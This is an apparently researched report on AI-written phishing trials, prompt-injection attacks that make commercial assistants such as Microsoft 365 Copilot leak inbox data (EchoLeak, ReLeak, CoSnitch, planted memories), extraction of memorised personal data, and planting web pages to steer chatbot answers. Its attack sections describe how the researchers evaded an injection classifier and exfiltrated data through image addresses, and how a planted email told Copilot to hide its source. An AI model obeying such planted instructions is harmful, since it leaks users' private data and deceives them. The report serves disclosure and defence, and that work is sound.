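Microsoft (2025) wrote in its October *Digital Defense Report* that AI-automated phishing emails had achieved click rates of 54 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for "standard attempts". The figures appear among Microsoft's own observations of attacks, so a reader could easily mistake them for measurements of real criminal campaigns.

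The click rates of 54 and 12 per cent almost certainly come from the trial with 101 volunteers. The sentence that gives them has no reference, but the paragraph's only note cites a 2024 preprint of the paper by Heiding and colleagues, and both rates match the paper exactly. The note is attached to a claim that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, which comes from the same work and is based on an economic model, not on actual earnings. Microsoft also lists the two rates among the headline figures in a separate summary, beside its own count of automated attempts to create accounts.

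"Standard attempts" is a fair description of the control email, which was adapted from ordinary spam. Later accounts describe it as written by people. PC Gamer's headline is *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often than human ones*, and *Microsoft: AI makes phishing 4.5x more effective and far more profitable*, a post on the blog of the email company Paubox, gives 12 per cent as the rate for emails "written manually".

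In that trial, the rate for emails written by human experts was 54 per cent, the same as for the automated ones. The 12 per cent was for a generic email that was meant to do badly. The gap was between a crude, untargeted message and careful, relevant ones, some of them written by people.

In Braunschweig, people clicked on the generic emails at about the same rate whether a person or a model had written them, and they clicked on the human writer's personalised emails far more often than on the models'. These results also contradict the idea that emails fool more people because an AI wrote them. In both trials, the models' advantage was that they could write an individual email for each person in seconds, for a few cents.

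### Earlier trials and larger ones

Human phishers did better than models when researchers first compared them. For *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models* (2024), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues sent emails to 112 people, again recruited around universities. They personalised the emails using participants' earlier answers to questions about their hobbies, the brands they bought and the newsletters they received.

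The paper gives every click rate as a range. Of the group that received emails written by GPT-4, 30 to 44 per cent clicked, compared with 19 to 28 per cent for generic phishing emails. The rate was 69 to 79 per cent for emails that people wrote using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a deceptive message credible and relevant, and 43 to 81 per cent for emails that GPT-4 wrote using the same rules. The rules helped GPT-4, but the last range is too wide to show whether it did better or worse than people using the rules without it.

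In 2023, IBM's security team X-Force also compared phishing emails written by a GPT model with emails written by human experts. According to Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, the model's emails did well there too, but the experts' emails did slightly better.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues present the result of their newer trial as a sign of rapid progress since the earlier one. The success rate of automated emails rose from between 30 and 44 per cent to 54 per cent, matching the human expert's. But the human rate had also fallen, from between 69 and 79 per cent, and this fall closed about as much of the gap as the automated emails' improvement did. The two trials used different human-written emails and different personal information, and with around 25 people per group, either rate could have changed a lot by chance. The researchers' ratings of the emails are better evidence of progress.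 The researchers judged that 71 per cent of the automated emails from 2024 needed no changes, compared with 25 per cent in 2023, although they knew which emails they were rating.

Other researchers have tested generic emails on far more people. Czybik and colleagues review three such trials:

- Weinz and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 36,699 people in three organisations. More than 30 per cent clicked in some cases, particularly in smaller companies, and the model's emails sometimes did better than traditional phishing.
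- Bethany and colleagues (2025) tested 9,129 people at a university with "lateral" phishing, which imitates an attack from an account inside the organisation. The model's emails could match those by people.
- Sniegowski (2025), in a master's thesis covering 23,743 people, found that emails from specially trained models often seemed more credible because they suited their context and were better written.

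All three used fixed templates, so they cannot show what researching each recipient adds. Their results, like those for Braunschweig's generic emails, indicate that a model can write an ordinary phishing message about as well as a person can. This ability is of limited use to a criminal who can copy or buy one good template and send it to thousands of recipients. A fluent model is more useful to someone who writes poorly in the victims' language, but these comparisons included only competent human writers.

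Most of these trials recruited students or employees, who may differ from the people criminals prefer to target. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports a test on 108 older volunteers, part of an investigation with Reuters. The model-written emails "successfully compromised" 11 per cent of them, or about 12 people. This shows that such emails work on some older people, but without a comparison group it does not show that older people are more vulnerable than others, or that human-written emails would have compromised fewer of them.

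### Why click rates from different trials do not compare

Across these trials, the click rate for emails written by language models ranges from under 4 per cent to over 50 per cent. These rates are not a sound basis for ranking models or populations, because they also seem to depend on the setting. Generic phishing emails, which involved no personal research by a language model, had click rates of about 4 per cent in Braunschweig, 12 per cent in the later trial by Heiding and colleagues, and at least 19 per cent in their earlier one.

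Differences in recruitment explain some of this. The Braunschweig trial included employees whether or not they wanted to take part, and some of them may rarely read their email. Volunteers for a study of marketing emails expect messages from strangers and have accepted a gift card for receiving them. They have also told the researchers what they work on, which makes it easier to send them a relevant offer.

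Employees in Braunschweig had just received training material and a warning, which may also have lowered the click rates. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment by Baillon and colleagues (2019), in which people clicked more often when nobody had warned them, and conclude that a real attacker would probably see higher rates than theirs. This is plausible, but the ratio of clicks on personalised emails to clicks on generic ones need not be higher too, since a warning about phishing might help people more against a familiar password notice than against a well-researched invitation.

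Filters can distort the results in two ways. An exemption like the one in Braunschweig lets every email through, so the click rate measures only how people respond and leaves out a defence that a criminal would face. Heiding and colleagues had no exemption, so their emails had to pass the ordinary filters of each participant's email provider. But when filters blocked some of the control emails in pilot tests, the researchers either dropped them or reworded them until they passed. Their 12 per cent is therefore the rate for spam made less suspicious than the original, and the rate per email sent would be lower for spam as criminals send it.

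The topic of an email can matter more than its author. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing experiments, includes a trial that sent 7,225 undergraduates imitation phishing emails on different topics. A threat about course registration got 37.3 per cent of them to click, compared with an average of 13.3 per cent across all the emails. Braunschweig's own earlier exercises point the same way on a smaller scale. In 2024, 5.3 per cent of academic staff clicked in a notice about email passwords, and 7.0 per cent of other staff clicked in one about passwords for video meetings. If the model's topic is much more or less tempting than the human's, a trial comparing their emails will mostly measure the effect of the topic.

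The studies also measure success differently. *Engineered Persuasion* measured "click intention" with a questionnaire that asked people what they would do with messages they knew were simulated. The Braunschweig trial and the one by Heiding and colleagues counted real clicks. No one in either trial was asked for a password or a payment, so nobody knows how many of the people who clicked would have lost something. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of this share in the literature, so they used one from online marketing for their profit calculations.

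Click counts are even less informative about romance scams, in which the scammer builds trust over weeks of messages before the victim pays. Heiding and Lermen argue that language models make such conversations possible on a large scale, because a model can keep up many at once and in languages the criminal does not speak. Sending each person one email and counting clicks cannot test that argument.

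## Tests on working chatbots: making an assistant pass on its user's data

If a chatbot can read its user's inbox, an outsider can write an email meant to make the chatbot send back confidential data. Unlike ordinary phishing, this does not depend on persuading the user to disclose anything, and in some cases the user does not even have to open the email. Security researchers have made commercial assistants leak data this way many times since 2023.

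### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an outsider steal data through an assistant:

- The assistant can read private data, such as emails or files.
- It also reads text that an outsider can write.
- It has a channel through which data can leave.

The theft requires text from an outsider, access to private data, and a channel for sending that data out. The outsider's text carries the prompt injection, which tells the model to find something private and send it through the channel. A chatbot without such a channel may still give its user a false summary after reading a malicious email, but it cannot send the inbox to a stranger.

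A user's data often leaves a chat through a feature that is not obviously a way to send it. For example, many chatbots can show pictures from the web in their replies. To display one, the user's browser requests it from the address in the reply, and the server at that address records the request. If the model has added a password to the end of the address, whoever runs the server now has the password.

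Willison lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and others. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher's account of attacks on Microsoft's assistants, explains why vendors focus on the channel. An office assistant has to read private data and outside emails to be useful, and nobody can reliably stop a model from following instructions in what it reads. So the channel is the only one of the three that a vendor can realistically control.

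### EchoLeak, from the email to the leak

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version that organisations provide to their staff. Researchers at Aim Security, which sold protection for AI systems, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is their own account of the flaw.

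To answer an employee's question, Copilot searches their mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, and places what it finds in the context. EchoLeak could expose anything in that context, including earlier messages in the conversation, but not company files that Copilot hadn't retrieved.

The outsider's text arrived in an ordinary email, which anyone could send. Microsoft had a classifier, a program meant to detect prompt injections and block them before they reached the model. The researchers got past it by writing as if to the human recipient, without mentioning AI or Copilot. Copilot also had to retrieve the email, so they made it long and covered many common workplace subjects, such as leave and onboarding new staff. This worked for questions on various topics, but Ravia does not report how often.

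To get the data out, the researchers first had Copilot produce a link with the data in its address. Copilot normally removed links to outside websites, but its filter did not catch links written in an alternative format. The user would still have had to click the link, so the researchers switched to an image, which the browser loads automatically. The browser accepted images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from any other address on request. That service passed the request, with the data in it, to the researchers' server.

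Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to click anything or open the email, although they did have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it as a source. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or picture.

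Microsoft finished repairing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything, and disclosed it on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external emails out of Copilot's context in some situations. These changes restrict Copilot's inputs and outputs but do not fix the model's underlying weakness.

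Of the barriers that failed, only the classifier was meant to recognise prompt injection. The link filter and the list of approved addresses were conventional web security, and both failed in familiar ways. The filter missed a variant, and the list included a service that would forward requests anywhere. A more careful vendor could have stopped this leak without any advance in AI.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world attack of its kind. Their case study relies on Aim's account, so it is not an independent test. "Real-world" here means that the product was real, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw. EchoLeak was new because it needed no click from the user, but it was not the first leak from this product. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack that a researcher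 reported in February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide the results in a link. The data left only if the user clicked that link.

### New abilities, new channels

The same research team, by then part of the security company Cato Networks, returned to Microsoft 365 Copilot a year later. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click attacks. According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), all three began like EchoLeak, with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary work question, and Microsoft's defences against prompt injection stopped none of them.

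The attacks differed in how they sent the data out. In one, Copilot put the data in the address of a picture, which Microsoft's Bing service then fetched. In another, Copilot saved a document containing a link, which Microsoft's background software later opened. The last used Copilot's ability to run short programs. These were supposed to have no network access, but the researchers found a way around the restriction.

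Microsoft fixed the three flaws between September and November 2026, and Cato knows of no customers who lost data. The case shows the weakness of blocking the ways data can leak one at a time. Copilot could now create files and run code, each of which added another way to leak data, and the model still followed instructions in a stranger's email.

### A link that types the question

In the consumer version of Copilot, an outsider could get text into the context without sending the chatbot anything to read. *CoSnitch* (2026), by the security company Varonis, describes a link that opened Copilot with a prompt already filled in. Normally the user would have had to press Enter to run the prompt, but an undocumented setting in the link made Copilot run it as soon as the page loaded, so one click was enough.

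The researchers learned of this setting by asking Copilot why a prompt could not run without the user's approval, and they kept asking about the reasons it gave. One of its explanations described the setting and the protections that were supposed to have disabled it. The setting still worked when the researchers tried it.

The prompt ran with all the access the user had given Copilot. Copilot could search Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar if the user had connected them, and in one test it retrieved an email containing a password. It then sent the data out by fetching a web page with the data in its address, which looked like any other request to summarise a page. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* notes that if a user had connected nothing, the attack could reach only what they had shared with Copilot.

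Copilot received the outsider's words as the user's own message, as with the "Summarize with AI" buttons described earlier. The software therefore has to provide the protection, which it can do by refusing to run a prompt that the user has not approved.

Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone used the attack on real victims. It told Microsoft about the attack in December 2025, and Microsoft released a fix on 18 August 2026.

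Varonis found a similar one-click flaw, called SearchLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft had fixed by June 2026. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a single link could make Rovo, an assistant from the business-software company Atlassian, leak company data until Atlassian fixed the flaw.

### Leaks that last

A stolen email is a single loss, but if an outsider can write to a chatbot's memory, the chatbot may keep leaking the user's data in later conversations, long after the user has closed the malicious page or file.

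Embrace The Red demonstrated this in Microsoft 365 Copilot with a document that looked like a biography of Albert Einstein. When the user asked for a summary, Copilot gave a normal one and ended it by asking whether it had been helpful. Answering yes or no triggered an instruction hidden in the document, and Copilot saved a new memory. From then on, whenever the user pasted a password into a conversation, Copilot displayed a small web page that loaded a file from the researcher's server, with the password in the file's address.

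The delay helped the attack succeed because the saved instruction took effect only after the user had replied, which made the action look more like something the user wanted. Copilot did show "Memory updated" in small type under the user's message, so an attentive user could have noticed.

Microsoft said it fixed the memory flaw in December 2025 and closed the channel in March 2026. The post describes the researcher's own demonstrations and mentions no victims. When the researcher retried a related attack on consumer Copilot some months later, Copilot consistently blocked the document, and Microsoft said it could no longer reproduce the result either.

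Varonis also planted memories in consumer Copilot through a web page that the user asked Copilot to summarise. In the company's example, the altered memory made Copilot say that a known security flaw posed no risk. Varonis describes such memories as "persisting forever", but also explains that users can delete them in the settings. They remain after a password change, so a user who changes their password may wrongly think the attack has ended.

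### Why nobody can say how common this is

| Flaw | What the user had to do | Reported | Repaired | Real victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Ask a question that made Copilot retrieve the email | January 2025 | May 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
| Copirate | Use Copilot with a malicious document | October 2025 | December 2025 to March 2026 | None mentioned |
| CoSnitch | Click a link | December 2025 | August 2026 | None known to Varonis |
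| ReLeak | Ask an ordinary work question | July and August 2026 | September to November 2026 | None known to Cato |

All four flaws were open for weeks or months after Microsoft learned of them, and for an unknown time before, so somebody else could have found them. The lack of known victims is reassuring, but some of these attacks leave few traces that a customer could find. According to Microsoft's documentation, as quoted by Embrace The Red, changes to Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory created no entries in the audit log as of April 2026.

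*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. An email with hidden instructions made the feature search the user's Gmail and visit a web address containing what it found. The request came from the service's own computers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring might have recorded nothing. In such a case, the customer depends on the vendor to notice the theft.

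ShadowLeak's discoverers reported that their finished attack succeeded in every one of their repeated tests, under conditions they had arranged. ChatGPT users who had never connected Gmail to Deep Research were not exposed to it, because the attack had no inbox to search. Researchers also publish the attacks that work and seldom count the attempts that failed, so a product's failure rate cannot be calculated from a list of disclosures. Many of these cases concern Microsoft, which may reflect where researchers looked.

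Vendors do not always act quickly, either. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, was still leaking users' data in August, two months after a researcher had warned the company. A researcher demonstrated this leak, too.

### Who decides how serious a flaw is

Most of these reports come from companies that sell security products. Ravia writes that no setting or user behaviour could have prevented EchoLeak, and then recommends Aim's own product. Varonis ends its report by offering a sales demonstration. Microsoft confirmed the flaws by repairing them, but the companies' commercial interest is a reason to treat words such as "unprecedented" or "silent" as advertising, and to judge each attack by what it needed and what it obtained.

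Vendors have an incentive to make their products look safe, but their severity scores do not always reflect it. Security specialists rate flaws from 0 to 10 on a common scale, the CVSS, based on how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much harm it could cause, but not on how often anyone exploits it. Microsoft gave EchoLeak, a flaw in its own product, 9.3, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

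The positions were reversed for SearchLeak. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Varonis called the flaw critical, Microsoft scored it 6.5 (medium) and the database again gave 7.5. Much of the gap arose because Microsoft lowered its score on the grounds that the victim had to click a link, whereas the database assessed the attack as needing no action by the user. The Next Web reported that Microsoft had also labelled the flaw critical on a separate scale of its own, so a headline could cite Microsoft for either rating.

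### Personal data memorised in training

A chatbot can also reveal personal data that is not in its context. Developers train language models on web text, which contains millions of pieces of personal information, according to *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026). A model memorises some of this text and can reproduce it. The person affected may never have used a chatbot. An attacker needs neither a malicious email nor a hidden channel, because the data appears in the reply.

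Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues established research on training data extraction with *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They prompted a model and found passages of its training text in what it wrote. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from models in commercial use.

A more recent experiment, in *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), shows that the basic method takes little skill. Researchers prompted GPT-J-6B, an older model that anyone can download, 5,000 times with only an empty email header. Averaged over three runs, the replies contained 374 different email addresses that appear in the model's training data, in a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. Those emails have been public for many years, so the experiment did not newly expose anyone, but it shows that a model can give out real people's details even when the prompt doesn't name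 them.

The researchers counted only addresses they could find in the training data. A model asked to finish a sentence that calls for an email address will almost always write something that looks like one, whether or not the address exists, so counting every plausible address would overstate leakage by including many invented ones.

A model may produce a correct email address without having memorised it. It can often guess the address from the person's name and their employer's web domain, as a human could. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) therefore controls for the cues in a prompt. A correct guess may be just as unwelcome to the person concerned, but it needs a different remedy, because removing their address from the training data would not prevent it.

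The risk also arises when a business fine-tunes a model, that is, trains it further on a smaller collection of data such as its own customer records. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), repetition in the training data explained less than 24 per cent of the variation in which personal details the researchers could extract. Removing only the most repeated details would probably leave much of the problem in place. Larger models could reveal more personal data even before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning did not consistently increase the amount for models of 8 to 12 billion parameters.

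These measurements come from models far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, and GPT-J-6B dates from 2021, so we cannot infer from them how much personal data a current commercial chatbot would reveal. Larger models may memorise more, but their makers can also filter replies or train the models to refuse such requests. Outsiders would find the combined effect hard to measure because the companies do not publish their training data, and without it a researcher cannot easily tell a memorised address from an invented one.

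## Tests on working chatbots: changing answers with planted web pages

A chatbot that searches the web may repeat an invented fact simply because somebody has published it, so an outsider can change its answers without hiding an instruction in an email. Journalists and researchers have tested this by publishing false articles and then asking chatbots about them.

### From a web page to an answer

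A web page can affect an answer only if it gets through several steps. First, the chatbot has to search the web, and it can answer many questions without searching, from what the model learned in training. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, cites an audit in which ChatGPT answered without a web search 57.8 per cent of the time.

If the chatbot does search, it gets a list of candidate pages. A reranker, a program that scores pages for relevance and credibility, helps choose the few that enter the model's context, as Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. The model reads those pages and writes a single answer, usually with links to some of them. The user never sees the pages that were not chosen.

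Martinez writes the chance that an answer cites a particular page as a product:

P(cited) = P(search) × P(retrieved, given a search) × P(cited, given retrieval)

Suppose a chatbot searches the web for half of all questions, finds a particular page in a fifth of those searches, and cites the page half the times it finds it. The chatbot then cites the page in 5 per cent of its answers. If the page's owner rewrites it so that the chatbot cites it every time it finds it, the figure doubles to 10 per cent. But if the new wording also halves the chance of finding the page, the figure stays at 5 per cent.

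Attackers can most easily change a chatbot's answer to a question that few web pages address. A planted page about the best phone has to compete with thousands of others, but on an obscure question it may be the only relevant one. The search then returns it, the reranker has no better page to place above it, and the model's input contains nothing that contradicts it.

In an experiment by Wan and colleagues, which Martinez summarises, models given conflicting sources tended to prefer text that addressed the question directly, often over text with signs of credibility such as scientific references. Someone who invents a subject can make a page match the question closely by giving it the exact title a user would type.

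### The hot dog champion

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tried this on a subject that no other web pages covered. A search specialist had told him that people were changing chatbots' answers with ordinary blog posts, he says in a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He wrote an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his personal website, which gets little traffic. It ranked real reporters, who had agreed to appear, alongside invented ones, and put Germain first. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, the article credited him with eating 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota championship that does not exist.

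Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results were repeating the ranking. Google's products copied the text almost word for word. Claude did not repeat it, but nobody has established why. Claude may have rejected the page as unreliable, failed to find it or not searched at all. Only the first would protect users from a planted page that ranked high in search results.

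Germain then wrote an article about imaginary traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. During the interview, the presenter typed the subject into Google, and the AI Overview named two of the invented officers. This time Germain did not run the search, but the subject again had no competing pages.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take the hot dog title by publishing an article about a later contest with herself in first place, but the chatbot still named Germain. He could not remember whether it was Google's chatbot or ChatGPT. He thinks it named him mainly because several pages already linked him to the title by then, including a BBC article that called the story false. If he is right, a few competing pages were enough to outweigh a planted one, and an article debunking a claim can help keep chatbots repeating it.

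Reports differ on how long the original claim lasted. When Gizmodo asked which tech journalists could eat the most hot dogs, Google's AI Overview replied that none were known for it, and ChatGPT made up a list of hypothetical champions. But The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026), dated 24 February, says the trick still worked on AI Overviews. Both reports could be correct. Audits that Martinez reviews found that slightly different wording changes the sources behind AI Overviews, and that only 18 per cent of the pages cited for the same queries overlapped across two months. Google and OpenAI may also have corrected this claim after the publicity without making their chatbots harder to manipulate.

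Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in fake papers. The papers mention *Star Trek* and *The Simpsons*, but Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search service, all accepted the condition as real, according to Futurism. ChatGPT called it probably made up, then said a few days later that it was real. Smithsonian Magazine writes that ChatGPT might have suggested bixonimania to someone who described only sore eyes and pink eyelids. An invented name may therefore be able to enter the answer to a common question, even when many other pages discuss the same symptoms.

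Germain's test shows that a chatbot can take its answer from a new page when no other page covers the question. It does not show whether he could have changed the answer to a question that many pages cover, such as which bank has the best savings account. He also tried only a few products and questions, so his results do not give a success rate.

### Ten AI search services and 27 planted articles

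In April 2026, Liu and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, ran a larger test that varied how much other content the planted articles had to compete with. They published 27 articles on nine public platforms, such as Medium and YouTube, that are open to posts from ordinary users and often cited by AI search services. The articles covered an invented concept, an opinion on a widely discussed subject, and an invented product. Each contained distinctive details that had not appeared in the services' earlier answers, so the researchers could recognise their own text.

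Over the following week they collected 1,004 answers from ten services, including ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity, Grok and several Chinese chatbots. Of these, 176 (17.5 per cent) cited a planted article and 7.5 per cent repeated one of the distinctive details. The invented concept accounted for 129 of the 176.

| Topic of the articles | Services that cited one within a week | Later answers with a citation | Later answers with a planted detail |
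|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion on a familiar subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The "later answers" are those a service gave from the day it first cited an article. They exclude services that never cited one, so these percentages are higher than an ordinary user's chance of seeing the planted text that week. But the contrast between topics supports the explanation of Germain's success, because the articles did best on topics nobody else had written about.

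The chatbots sometimes linked to a planted article without repeating what it said. On the invented concept, ChatGPT cited a planted article in 35 per cent of its later answers and repeated a planted detail in 10 per cent. Perplexity cited one in 37.1 per cent but never repeated a planted detail. Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance, repeated planted details in 65.7 per cent. Each figure is based on 20 to 35 answers, so small differences between services mean little.

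In a separate test on little-discussed topics, articles on platforms that a service often cited appeared in its answers sooner than matching articles on platforms it seldom cited. Articles on the researchers' own WordPress site got no citations within a week, even after 40 posts.

This seems to contradict Germain's success with a personal website. One possible reason is that he is an established journalist, so search engines may already have indexed his site and rated it as reliable, while a new blog has no such history. The topics also differed, and even a little-discussed topic has some other pages that a service can cite. Neither test isolated these factors. Together, the tests suggest that an unknown person with a new website would find it harder to repeat Germain's result than the news coverage implied.

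Such a person could post on a better-known website. In the researchers' survey of 17,211 citations, each service's 20 most-cited websites accounted for between 20.5 and 70.8 per cent of its citations. The researchers then tried to open accounts on 22 publishing platforms connected with commonly cited sites, and found that 15 had few or moderate barriers to joining and posting.

They also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote a made-up research topic. The firm published 13 posts, and within an hour one AI search service had cited a post and repeated planted details. The test shows that this kind of promotion can be bought, but it was a single purchase, again on a topic that no other web pages covered, so it doesn't show how often the promotion works.

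### Rewording a page the model already has

Marketers usually want a page to do better against real competitors. Research on this began with *GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the term generative engine optimisation. According to Martinez, the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the top five Google results for each of 10,000 queries and had it write answers from them. They then altered one of the five pages, for example by adding quotations, and measured how that page's share of the answer changed.

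The main measure, position-adjusted word count, is the share of the answer's words attributed to a page, with words near the start counting for more. The five pages' shares add up to 100 per cent, so a page can gain only what others lose. An unaltered page averaged 19.3 per cent. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2 per cent, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2 per cent. Keyword stuffing, an old search-engine spam technique, lowered it to 17.7 per cent.

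The paper's best-known claim, that these methods boost visibility "by up to 40%", comes mainly from the quotations, which raised the share from 19.3 to 27.2 per cent. That is a gain of 7.9 percentage points, or 41 per cent of the starting share. Every page in the experiment was already in the model's context, so the result does not show whether a chatbot is more likely to find a page, although marketers often present it as a promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. A follow-up on Perplexity also skipped the search, because the researchers uploaded the texts as files.

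Puerto and colleagues (2025) found much weaker effects with C-SEO Bench, a set of tests with about 1,900 queries in six subject areas. As Martinez reports, only three of 54 combinations of rewriting method and subject area brought a significant improvement, and none of the three involved answering questions. Some rewrites lowered a page's rank. Moving a page higher in the model's context helped more than most rewrites.

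These results conflict less than they appear to. Aggarwal and colleagues altered one page out of five and measured its share of the words in the answer. Puerto and colleagues measured ranking instead, and they let several competitors use the same methods, which reduced the gains. Rewriting a page can give it an extra sentence in an answer without raising its rank, and the advantage disappears once every rival does the same.

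Both studies also fixed the set of pages in advance, which is still the usual approach, according to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026). Kim and colleagues (2026) added a search step, which Martinez considers crucial, in SAGEO Arena, where a search system chose from 171,003 documents. Rewriting the main text of pages reduced their presence among the top 20 results by about 9 per cent and their final citations by 6 per cent. Wording that makes a model more likely to cite a page it has already been given can make that page harder to find through search.

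The evidence that any of this brings visitors is even weaker. In one study that Martinez reviews, the number of visitors ChatGPT sent to a website rose 5.7-fold after its owners optimised some pages, but visits to the pages they hadn't changed also rose 3.5-fold because more people were using ChatGPT. A statistical model attributed a further 1.8-fold increase to the optimisation, but a check on a period before the changes could not rule out chance.

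### Instructions and tailored text in product pages

Besides rewording web pages, attackers can plant instructions to the model in them. In 2024 Pfrommer and colleagues used this technique, called prompt injection, to raise products by about three places in rankings from one of Perplexity's models. The researchers gave the model the pages' addresses, so it did not have to find them. Nestaas and colleagues (2025) increased the rate at which systems recommended an invented camera from 34.0 to 59.4 per cent. Martinez calls this the strongest published demonstration across several systems, though the products have changed since.

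CORE, a method from Jin and colleagues (2026), manipulates a model's product rankings without a hidden command. It adds text to a product's description, has the model rank the products, and revises the text until that product comes first. In their tests, the model received a fixed list of ten products with the target always last, and the added text could include made-up customer reviews.

Kong, Wang and colleagues tested CORE on public web pages in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026). They invented 80 brands and published six pages for each: an original description with customer reviews, and five versions rewritten by different methods, including CORE. The products had the same specifications and almost the same price. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each brand's six addresses in shuffled order and asked for a ranking. CORE's page came first for 76.3 per cent of brands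 on ChatGPT, 67.5 per cent on Grok and 66.3 per cent on Gemini. A random choice would put it first about 17 per cent of the time.

On ChatGPT, all five kinds of rewrite ranked above the original on average. This does not necessarily contradict C-SEO Bench, because Kong and colleagues compared practically identical products, which left the models little except wording to rank them by. The originals were also easy to outrank because a program had filled them in from templates. In a real shop, a rival product's better quality or lower price could matter more than the wording.

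CORE had advantages of its own. Before the test, its developers' software used ChatGPT's rankings of the live pages to revise the losing pages, and the other methods did not get this final round of revision. Three of the six researchers had also worked on CORE. Its success on Gemini and Grok is more convincing than its success on ChatGPT, because the feedback came only from ChatGPT.

Even so, the ranking depended heavily on how the researchers presented the pages. With equal prices, CORE won 73.8 per cent of ChatGPT's rankings when its address came last in the list and 93.8 per cent when it came first. With Gemini, CORE won 82.5 per cent when the addresses were shuffled, but only 23.8 per cent from last place and 28.8 per cent from first. Position could explain this only if CORE nearly always won from the middle of the list and seldom from either end, so something else, perhaps Gemini itself,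 may have changed between the runs.

Claude usually ranked CORE's page last. It received the text directly instead of opening web pages, and ranked the original first for 44.9 per cent of the brands. This resembles the result of the hot dog test, but it does not show that Claude resists optimised text in general. Claude ranked the rewrite by another method, E-GEO, first almost as often as the original, so it may have ranked CORE's page low only because of the writing style.

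### Where honest optimisation ends

Martinez proposes four conditions for an honest rewrite. The facts and their qualifications must stay true, and any statistics, reviews and references must be genuine. The page must not contain hidden commands to the model. Its author must disclose the commercial interest and treat competitors fairly. A restaurant owner can state the opening hours more clearly under these conditions but cannot write the restaurant's reviews, even if the page contains no commands to a chatbot.

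By this standard, adding statistics, one of the original techniques of generative engine optimisation, often counts as manipulation. Aggarwal and colleagues did not strictly require the added statistics to be true. When Kong and colleagues applied the technique to 80 product descriptions, it added figures to all of them that the products' specifications did not support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention".

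The platform that Kong and colleagues built rejects hidden characters, links, code and malicious text, but it publishes unsupported figures and flags them only in a separate file. Liu and colleagues believed their invented articles complied with the rules of the sites that published them. Under OpenAI's rules, described earlier, its models should not treat instructions in web pages as authoritative. A model that followed these rules perfectly would ignore a command on Germain's page, but it could still treat his ranking as true. Google has a rule against steering its AI answers, which companies and even states have tried to do.

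### Planting text in training data

All these methods depend on a page that the chatbot reads when someone asks a question. An outsider can also try to get text into a model's training data, so that the model learns from it and needs no search. This is slower, because the text has to be online when a developer collects data and pass the developer's filters, and it has no effect until the new model is released.

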